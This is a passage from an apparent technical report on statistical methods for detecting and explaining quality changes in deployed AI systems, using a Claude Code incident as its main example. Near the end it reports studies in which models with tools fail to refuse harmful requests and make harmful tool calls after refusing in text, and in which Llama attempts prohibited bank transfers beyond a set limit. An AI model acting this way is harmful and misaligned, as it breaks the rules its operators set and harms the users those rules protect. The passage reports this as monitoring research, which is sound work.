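Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated this problem for ecologists, who often have only 10 to 50 yearly readings. Li used binary segmentation with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard penalty, and counted how often it chose the correct number of breaks. With one break, the method reached 80% accuracy with 30 readings and a shift of twice the noise, or with 50 readings and a shift of 1.5 times the noise. With two breaks, it needed 50 readings and a shift of five times the noise, which would be a 14-point drop on the imaginary monitor. When the method was wrong,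 it usually found too few breaks, so finding none is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Correlated noise made this worse. With 18 readings, two breaks and a shift of five times the noise, the success rate fell from 75% with independent noise to 35% with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring readings. PELT, a different method, stayed at 85 to 91% with the 2σ² ln n penalty, and Li recommends it for correlated data. But Li estimated σ from the differences between neighbouring readings, which gives only about 40% of the true variance when the correlation is 0.6. The penalty is then too small, so PELT finds both real and false breaks more easily. All the correlated series in Li's comparison contained two real breaks, so we can't tell from them how often PELT finds breaks in a system that never changed.

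There are several ways to recover some of the missed breaks, each with a cost:

- A double maximum test computes the best F statistic for one break, two breaks and so on up to a limit such as five, and compares the largest with a threshold that allows for all of them. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* recommends it as the first step because it can detect temporary changes and is almost as powerful as a test that assumes the right number of breaks. Tests that add one break at a time often stop too early.
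- *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026) starts with too many candidate breaks and deletes the least useful one at a time, stopping as soon as a deletion fails to improve the penalised score. The paper introduces this rule because penalties tend to undercount breaks when changes are frequent. The analyst still has to calibrate the penalty.
- If the analyst has reason to believe that a reversal restored the old system, the model can use one level for the readings before the change and after the reversal. The software by Kim and Qu allows such restrictions. They make tests more powerful when they are true, but here they would have been wrong for anybody who switched to Opus 4.7.

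The minimum segment length also limits which changes the model can detect. *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series* (2017) leaves this minimum to the user, and Bennedsen and colleagues set it at 2.5 million years for their climate record. If the minimum is 15% of the series, a common choice for a single break, no segment in the Claude Code example can be shorter than about 16 days. That excludes four of the five segments between the first change and the last reversal. A three-day minimum would allow all five, but it would also let the model treat three consecutive readings that were unusual by chance as a segment.

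When breaks are far apart, the interval for each break's date is the same as if that break were the only one. This fails when the intervals are wider than the segments between breaks. For example, the reversals of 7 and 10 April were three days apart, and 200 prompts a day are too few to date either one to within three days.

### Separate series for each slice of traffic

The routing error of August 2025 was a single change that affected only some requests, so adding more breaks to the model does not help date it. If a share s of requests gets worse by δ, the average moves by only sδ. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square of this drop, so it is a hundred times larger for a fault that reaches a tenth of traffic than for the same fault reaching all of it.

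The remedy is to keep a separate series for each slice of traffic, such as each model, platform, server type or kind of session. In the 2025 example, only 1.6 of the monitor's 200 daily prompts reached the wrong servers, but their failure rate was 30 percentage points higher. The half-width for that slice alone is therefore 11 × 0.16 / (0.3² × 1.6), or about 12 days, compared with 1,530 days for the average across all prompts. If all 200 prompts went to the affected servers, the half-width would be about two hours.

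Anthropic could have split its data this way, because it knows which server answered each request. Outsiders usually can't, but they can split theirs by platform, model and type of task. The platform made a large difference in 2025. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. For the Claude Code bug, it would have helped to separate out tasks with a pause of more than an hour in the middle, which take longer to run but need no extra prompts.

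Slicing has drawbacks when the analyst does not know in advance which slice matters. Dividing 200 prompts among ten slices leaves 20 for each. If a 6-point drop affected all traffic equally, the interval for its date would have a half-width of 24 days in each slice, compared with 2.4 days in the overall series, so the overall series is worth keeping as well. Ten slices also need stricter thresholds to keep false alarms down.

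When an overall test finds a change, the analyst still has to work out which slices it affected. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) studies this step. In its simulations, every method did worse when the break was close to one end of the series, because the shorter segment had too little data to locate the break and tell which series had changed. A fault that started last week presents the same problem because it is close to the end of the series.

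*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes software that fits one or more common break dates to several series, which suits slices that changed at the same moment. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* describes a variant for rollouts that reach one region shortly before another, in which the analyst fixes the order of the breaks but not their dates.

### The worst-affected share

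Damage is sometimes concentrated in certain conversations even when nobody knows which slice of traffic to check. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many more than others. A monitor can take advantage of this concentration by tracking the share of very bad conversations instead of average quality.

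Suppose the 200 daily prompts form 20 conversations of ten tasks each, and call a conversation bad if it fails at least six tasks. With a pass rate of 80%, only 0.64% of conversations are bad, or about one every eight days. With a pass rate of 50%, 38% are bad. If the wrong servers have the 50% pass rate and handle 16% of conversations, about 1.3 conversations a day will be bad. That is about eight in six days, compared with fewer than one if all servers had the 80% pass rate.

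At the initial rate of 0.8%, this measure gives a signal roughly twice as strong as the average does, which is as good as sending four times as many prompts. That still isn't enough, because the expected number of bad conversations over the 24 days before the amplification rises only from about 3 to 4.5.

Stickiness also makes results from a small monitor erratic. In the extreme case, where all the prompts sent on one day go to the same server, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one day between 5 and 29 August when every prompt reached an affected server. An analyst who treats the 200 prompts as independent would take that day's results as overwhelming evidence of a general change. Running the battery from several accounts at different times of day makes this mistake less likely.

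Examining how the system carries out tasks can also help when pass rates do not show the damage. After the Claude Code complaints, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls, steps in which the assistant reads or edits a file or runs a command. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ judged that the symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation closely, although that explanation does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis. The sessions were ordinary work rather than a fixed set of tests, so a change in the tasks could also have contributed to the shift.

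### Transition curves for gradual changes

A change can also reach traffic in stages. Suppose an update lowers the pass rate by 6 points and rolls out to everybody at a steady pace over ten days. The average pass rate falls gradually from 80% to 74%, and the best-fitting jump lands in the middle of that decline, five days after the rollout began. Running more prompts would make this date look more certain without correcting it.

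Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing activation functions into segmented regression model to address lag effects*, add a transition curve, F(t), to the segmented model:

y(t) = b0 + b1·t + F(t)·[δ + γ(t − τ)] + noise

F(t) is 0 until the change starts at τ, rises to 1 over the next L days, and then stays at 1. The rise can be linear, with F(t) = (t − τ)/L, or S-shaped, with a slow start and end. For a staged rollout, F(t) is the share of traffic that has the update.

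A simulation study compared this model with ordinary segmented regression on series of 60 readings, in which the slope changed by 2 units per period after reading 30. It covered 60 scenarios with 1,000 series each, and the transitions lasted between 2 and 10 periods. The ordinary model's estimate of the change in slope was off by 43% on average, compared with 9% for this model with a straight transition and 8% with an S-shaped one. For transitions of ten periods, the ordinary model's error was 74%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 0.23% of the time.

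The simulated series also jumped by 60 units, thirty times the change in slope per period. An unfinished jump of that size tilts the fitted line a lot, so ignoring a transition would usually cause less error than these figures suggest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues gave the model the correct starting date and length of the transition. They warn that the model does worse than ordinary regression when there is no transition.

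Somebody dating an unrecorded rollout knows neither its start nor its length. The start can still be estimated by trying every combination of τ and L. Moving a steady transition by one day changes each of the L readings within it by δ/L points. If the levels before and after are well known, this gives

standard error of the start = σ√L / δ

when L is known, and twice as much when the readings have to supply L as well. For the 6-point drop over ten days, the standard error is 2.83 × √10 / 6, or 1.5 days, if the analyst knows that the rollout took ten days, and 3 days otherwise. The corresponding 95% intervals are about ±3 and ±6 days, compared with ±2.4 days for a sudden drop.

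Bennedsen and colleagues allow for gradual transitions by letting each reading depend partly on the one before. If the coefficient for this dependence is 0.8, a change in the underlying level is 67% complete after five readings. The analyst doesn't have to assume how long the transition lasts, but the same coefficient also has to describe any correlation in the noise, and it may not be possible to separate the two from the readings. In their simulations, the intervals for the break dates were generally adequate when the breaks were large and the dependence was constant, but often too narrow when the dependence could change at each break.

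Gradual changes may become more common in Claude Code. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that could make the product less capable. That should help the company catch faults while they affect few people, but it will make it harder for outsiders to date the start of a change. Suppose an update that lowers performance by 6 points reaches 1% of users in the first week, 10% in the second and everybody in the third. Average performance would be 0.06 points below its original level in the first week, 0.6 in the second and 6 in the third. The monitor would date the change to the start of the third week, two weeks after the first users got it.

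If the company assigns the update by account, an outsider can date the start of the rollout more precisely by running a small probe from many accounts. Each account then shows a sudden change on the day it gets the update. With 20 accounts, there is an 18% chance that at least one is among the first 1% of accounts to be updated, and an 88% chance that at least one is among the first 10%. The rollout must have started by the day the earliest of these accounts changed.

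## From a date to a cause

An analyst can use a break date to start looking for a cause, but the system may not have changed at all. Users may have sent harder requests, or the scorer may have become stricter, and either would cause the same drop in the series. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, makes the general point that detecting drift does not establish its cause. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, lists a provider's silent update, a shift in what users send and a broken evaluation as different failures because each needs a different repair. The analyst can check the inputs and the scorer with stored data, so it makes sense to do that before searching release logs.

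### Did the inputs change?

Suppose a coding assistant passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 20% of its tasks are hard, its average pass rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If users then start sending more hard tasks, so that 40% are hard, the average falls to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. A segmented regression could date this 8-point drop correctly even though the assistant is as good as before at both kinds of task.

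An analyst can correct for a change in the task mix by computing a pass rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates with the same weights in both periods. When the weights are the task shares from before the break, the average is 82% in both periods, so the whole drop came from the change in mix. A fixed test battery also avoids the problem, because its task shares never change.

If the system changed as well, the split between the system and the task mix depends on which task shares are used as weights. Suppose the pass rate on hard tasks also fell, from 50% to 40%. The new average is then 70%, a drop of 12 points. With the old shares as weights, the system accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the mix for the other 10. With the new shares, the system accounts for 4 and the mix for 8. Both splits are correct, because 2 points is the system's loss on the tasks users sent before and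 4 is its loss on the tasks they send now. Social scientists have long split gaps this way with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes it as a forerunner of the methods for AI models.

Fixed weights fail when users send a kind of task that nobody sent before, because it has no old pass rate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two periods only on inputs that are common in both. If p is a task type's old share and q its new share, its weight is proportional to

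pq / (p + q)

A new type has p = 0, so it gets no weight. In the first example, the weights are 72% easy and 28% hard, for an average of 78.8%. Of the 8-point drop, 3.2 points come from moving from the old mix to the shared one, 4.8 points come from moving from the shared mix to the new one, and none come from the system. For inputs without clear types, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each input came from, and give the most weight to inputs for which the prediction is least certain.

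Task types have to depend on the prompt alone. If somebody labels tasks "hard" because the assistant failed them, a decline in the assistant's performance will look like a shift toward harder tasks. A change in the system can also change the mix of tasks, since people rephrase requests that fail and stop sending ones that never work. A shift in the mix just after a suspected update may therefore be an effect of the update.

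### Did the measurement change?

The scorer is often another language model, which somebody can update or re-prompt without telling the people who read the scores. *Who Drifted* measured how much two such changes shift the scores of identical answers. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 2 to 7 points out of 100. Telling an unchanged model to grade more strictly lowered summary scores by 10 to 23 points, more than most of the drops in this report's examples.

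Rescoring archived replies is an easy way to separate a change in the scorer from a change in the system. If the average score fell from 80 to 74, and today's scorer gives the replies from before the break an average of 75, the scorer accounts for 5 of the 6 points and the system for 1. For a long series, it is better to rescore every reply with one frozen scorer, such as a downloaded model with fixed settings, in random order and with dates hidden.

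Adding 5 points to every new score can replace rescoring only if the scorer shifted all scores equally. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by giving old and new versions of three judge models the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is mostly a shift in the average. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no correction could recover the differences between those proposals. When the researchers used it to pick the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed.

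The Mistral model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews would probably not have noticed a problem. It also still separated good work from bad when it scored code reviews. Zhang and Yang therefore propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples from the same field before relying on it.

*Who Drifted* describes a way to monitor the judge continuously by having it repeatedly rescore a fixed set of 200 answers that humans have already graded. An update to the product cannot affect those answers, so a change in their scores has to come from the judge. When the judge rescored one fixed answer for every five new ones, the method correctly attributed the stricter grading to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. But with only 50 fixed answers, and one rescored for every twenty new ones, it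 attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where the only change was a simulated one in the judge. The false drop in the product's scores triggered an alarm before the judge had rescored enough fixed answers to show that it had changed. The method also attributes the change to the judge when the alarms for the product's scores and the fixed answers come close together, even if the system changed too, so the archived replies still need rescoring.

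The software that reads the verdicts can also cause a break. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judge models debated which of two answers was better, and accuracy changed by up to 32 points between the first and last rounds. The software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. It did not save the raw replies, so Yang and colleagues could not determine how much of the change came from debate and how much from unreadable verdicts.

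The last check on the measurement is to compare the stored requests from before and after the break, character by character. The prompt template, temperature, reply length limit and reasoning setting should be identical. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change in one of Kaplan's fine-tuned models, so a different reasoning setting could easily create or conceal a break. Settings that the monitor leaves out of its requests are the easiest to miss, because the provider chooses them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, a monitor that relied on the default would have behaved differently without any edit to its files. For users who also kept the default, that was a real change in the product, although the model's weights were the same.

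### Comparing series that share components

If the replies did get worse on the same prompts, a second series can help locate the fault. It should share some components with the first and differ in others:

| What fell | What stayed level | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The same model through its API | The product's prompt, tools, default settings and handling of past messages |
| A model at one provider | The same model at another provider | The first provider's hardware, serving software or copy of the weights |
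| The product and the API | Other models from the same company | The model itself or the servers that run it |
| Everything, including a downloaded model on the tester's own machine | Nothing | The battery, the scorer or the testing software |

One comparison can rule out several causes, as it did in Anthropic's investigation in spring 2026. Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API and its inference layer, the servers that run the models, were unaffected. This ruled out the explanations users tend to suspect first, such as new weights or cheaper hardware. The remaining possibility was the software around the model in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, and all three faults were there.

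An outsider could have made a similar comparison by running the same tasks through Claude Code and through the API, but the layers are not completely separate. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning acted through an API option that Claude Code attached to its requests. A tester would have missed the bug with plain API requests, but should have been able to reproduce it by copying Claude Code's requests exactly, including that option. The analyst therefore has to know which parts of a request the two series share.

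Both series are also noisy, so a statistically significant drop in the product series alone is not enough to conclude that only the product changed. Suppose each series gets 200 prompts a day for ten days on each side of the break, with a pass rate near 80%. The standard error of the change in each series is about 1.3 points. If the product falls by 3.5 points and the API by 1.5, only the product's drop is significant. But the difference between the two drops is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.8, so the same fault could have affected both equally.

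### Matching the interval to events

The remaining possible causes are the events inside the confidence interval. If a company ships five releases a day and the interval is ±2.4 days, it contains 4.8 × 5 = 24 releases. The search seems slightly easier for Claude Code, judging by its version numbers. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 on 10 April and had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116 on 20 April. That is 15 version numbers in ten days, or about seven per interval, not counting server-side changes that need no new version.

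A match between an interval and an event is good evidence only if it would rarely happen by chance. If the company ships every day, a 4.8-day interval will always contain a release, whatever caused the break. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. An event that happens at that rate would fall inside a randomly placed 4.8-day interval only about 1.1% of the time. An announced model replacement inside the interval is therefore a strong lead, unlike a routine release.

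The analyst can use the comparison series to shorten the list, for example by ruling out every change to the servers. The analyst should also add some events from before the interval, because a change released to users in stages can produce a break weeks after the release began.

A language model might help to rank the remaining candidates. After the incident, Anthropic ran its automated code review on the code changes that introduced the reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic did not report how many harmless changes the same review would flag, which matters as much as whether it finds the bug when there are 24 releases to check.

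### Reverting one change at a time

An ablation can identify the cause of a change when the date alone cannot. The tester removes one change, leaves everything else in place and runs the same tests again. Anthropic's staff did this with individual lines of Claude Code's system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. They found that the faulty instruction caused the 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction had limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. For Opus 4.7, the date could not have separated the instruction's effect from the model's, because both were released on the same day.

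To detect a drop of δ in a pass rate p four times out of five, at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/δ)² prompts

For p = 80%, detecting a 6-point drop takes about 700 prompts, and detecting a 3-point drop takes about 2,800. Testing 24 releases separately for a 6-point drop would take about 17,000 prompts and would falsely flag about one harmless release by chance. Repeatedly halving the set of releases would find a single faulty one in about five comparisons, and ablation could then find the change responsible within that release.

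Removing one change at a time can give misleading results when changes interact. Anthropic reported that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose two instructions are harmless separately but lower the score by 6 points together. Removing either one restores all 6 points, so each appears to have caused the whole drop, even though adding either one alone to the old prompt has no effect. A tester who runs both kinds of experiment will see the conflict and can then test the pair.

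Reverting a change for all users at once is less conclusive than an ablation, because anything else that happened that day could explain a recovery. An A/B test avoids this by giving the change to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest over the same days. According to VS Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026), the team tests most changes to the software around Copilot's models both this way and on offline tasks. In one such A/B test, GitHub found that making Copilot's command-line assistant delegate work more selectively reduced tool failures per session by 23%, and it could attribute the improvement to that change without a break date.

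A/B tests can complicate other investigations. An unrelated internal experiment was one reason Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the reasoning bug at first. Outsiders can usually run experiments only on the parts they control, such as their own prompts or an older build of the product, if it still works.

### When the trigger is an added tool

A new tool can change a system's answers even if the model hardly ever uses it. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 500 simple questions with and without access to a related tool that could not help. They got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, dropping from 99.4% to 23.4% although it used the tool on just 7.8% of the questions. For example, it could name the anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide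 weather information.

Flash-Lite's pass rate would have collapsed, but a monitor that counted tool calls would have shown little. The effect also depends heavily on the model, since Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. Paturi and colleagues recovered most of the lost answers by adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt. An operator who makes a similar edit a week after connecting a tool could therefore create a second break in the opposite direction.

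Models tend to refuse less often when they can use tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with images and let them use tools such as zooming and text recognition. The share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image made almost no difference, which suggests that using a tool matters more than what it returns.

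Even among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, the share of replies that opened by describing the image rose from about 19% to 52%. A series that tracks the first words of each reply could therefore show a break where the refusal rate shows none. Reply length may change for the same reason, though the change in openings does not establish that.

Among requests that models had refused without tools, Takehi and colleagues found almost no failures unless the model called a tool. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusals fell by 6 to 39 points when tools were merely visible. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools had little consistent effect. Rodríguez and colleagues checked for harmful tool calls when tools were present and used a judge model when they were not, so some of the difference could come from the scoring.

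The most serious changes may not appear in the text. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), models handled requests for bank transfers under a $1,000 limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool and the same rules, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. A battery that scored only text would have shown perfect compliance in both conditions. Counting only completed transfers would also have understated the change. In the complex scenarios, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer 82% of the time when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one only 41% of the time when the software allowed them.

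A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a harmful tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that this happened with 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its tests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five open models often made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat. Only the tool prompts in that study named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Still, an operator who adds a tool should keep separate series for written refusals, attempted calls and completed calls.

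A tool can raise or lower performance on ordinary work. GitHub cut the default tools in its coding assistant from 40 to 13, which raised success rates on benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced response time by an average of 400 milliseconds. In *InData* (2025), large models did better with all 100 available tools, while smaller ones did better with only those they needed. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy when either a chat tool or a planning tool was removed from agents that diagnose software faults, but removing the tool that reads system logs clearly lowered accuracy. With only 25 runs per setup, though, the test could have missed a fairly large effect from the first two removals.

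The cause may also be the instructions for using a tool rather than the tool itself. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that when the company gave its code reviewer new search tools, reviews cost more and found fewer problems in benchmarks. Engineers kept the tools and rewrote the instructions for using them. The reviewer then made a similar number of tool calls, but in production its average cost was about 20% lower than with the old setup, at the same quality. Both changes would have shown up in cost per review, but the second would not have shown up in a count of tool calls. Anyone who tests an added tool by removing it should therefore test its instructions separately.

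### Records that make estimation unnecessary

A good log gives the date of a change directly. The simplest such log stores, with every reply, a fingerprint of the system prompt, tool definitions and settings, along with the build number and the exact time. If any of the fingerprinted items changes, the change happened between the first reply with a new fingerprint and the reply before it, however small its effect on behaviour.

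For an application that looks things up, the log needs to identify the retrieved documents as well as the prompt and the build. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such an application into eight stages, from the user's request to the final reply, and argues for logging at every stage. The sources of drift it lists include a refreshed search index, which can change the answers while the model, prompt and build number stay the same.

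No single party usually holds all of these records:

| Record | Model provider | Company that built the product | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and serving software | Yes | Only if the provider discloses them | Only if the provider discloses them |
| System prompt and tool definitions | In the requests it receives | Yes | Sometimes |
| Product build number | Not usually | Yes | Often |
| Search index and retrieved documents | Only text included in requests | Yes | Sometimes, as citations |
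| Assignment to A/B tests | For its own tests | For its own tests | Rarely |

Chishti and colleagues recommend saving a model identifier and a timestamp with every test, but Claude's web interface gave them no fixed version identifier, so they had to rely on the displayed model name. Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code, so it could see every row of the table for its own product, but it still took more than a week to find and confirm the reasoning bug. With a complete log, nobody has to estimate when something changed, but someone still has to test which change caused the problem.

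Users can record more about their sessions than they usually do. For example, anyone who had stored Claude Code's build number with each session in April 2026 could have checked whether the assistant's forgetfulness stopped with version 2.1.101.
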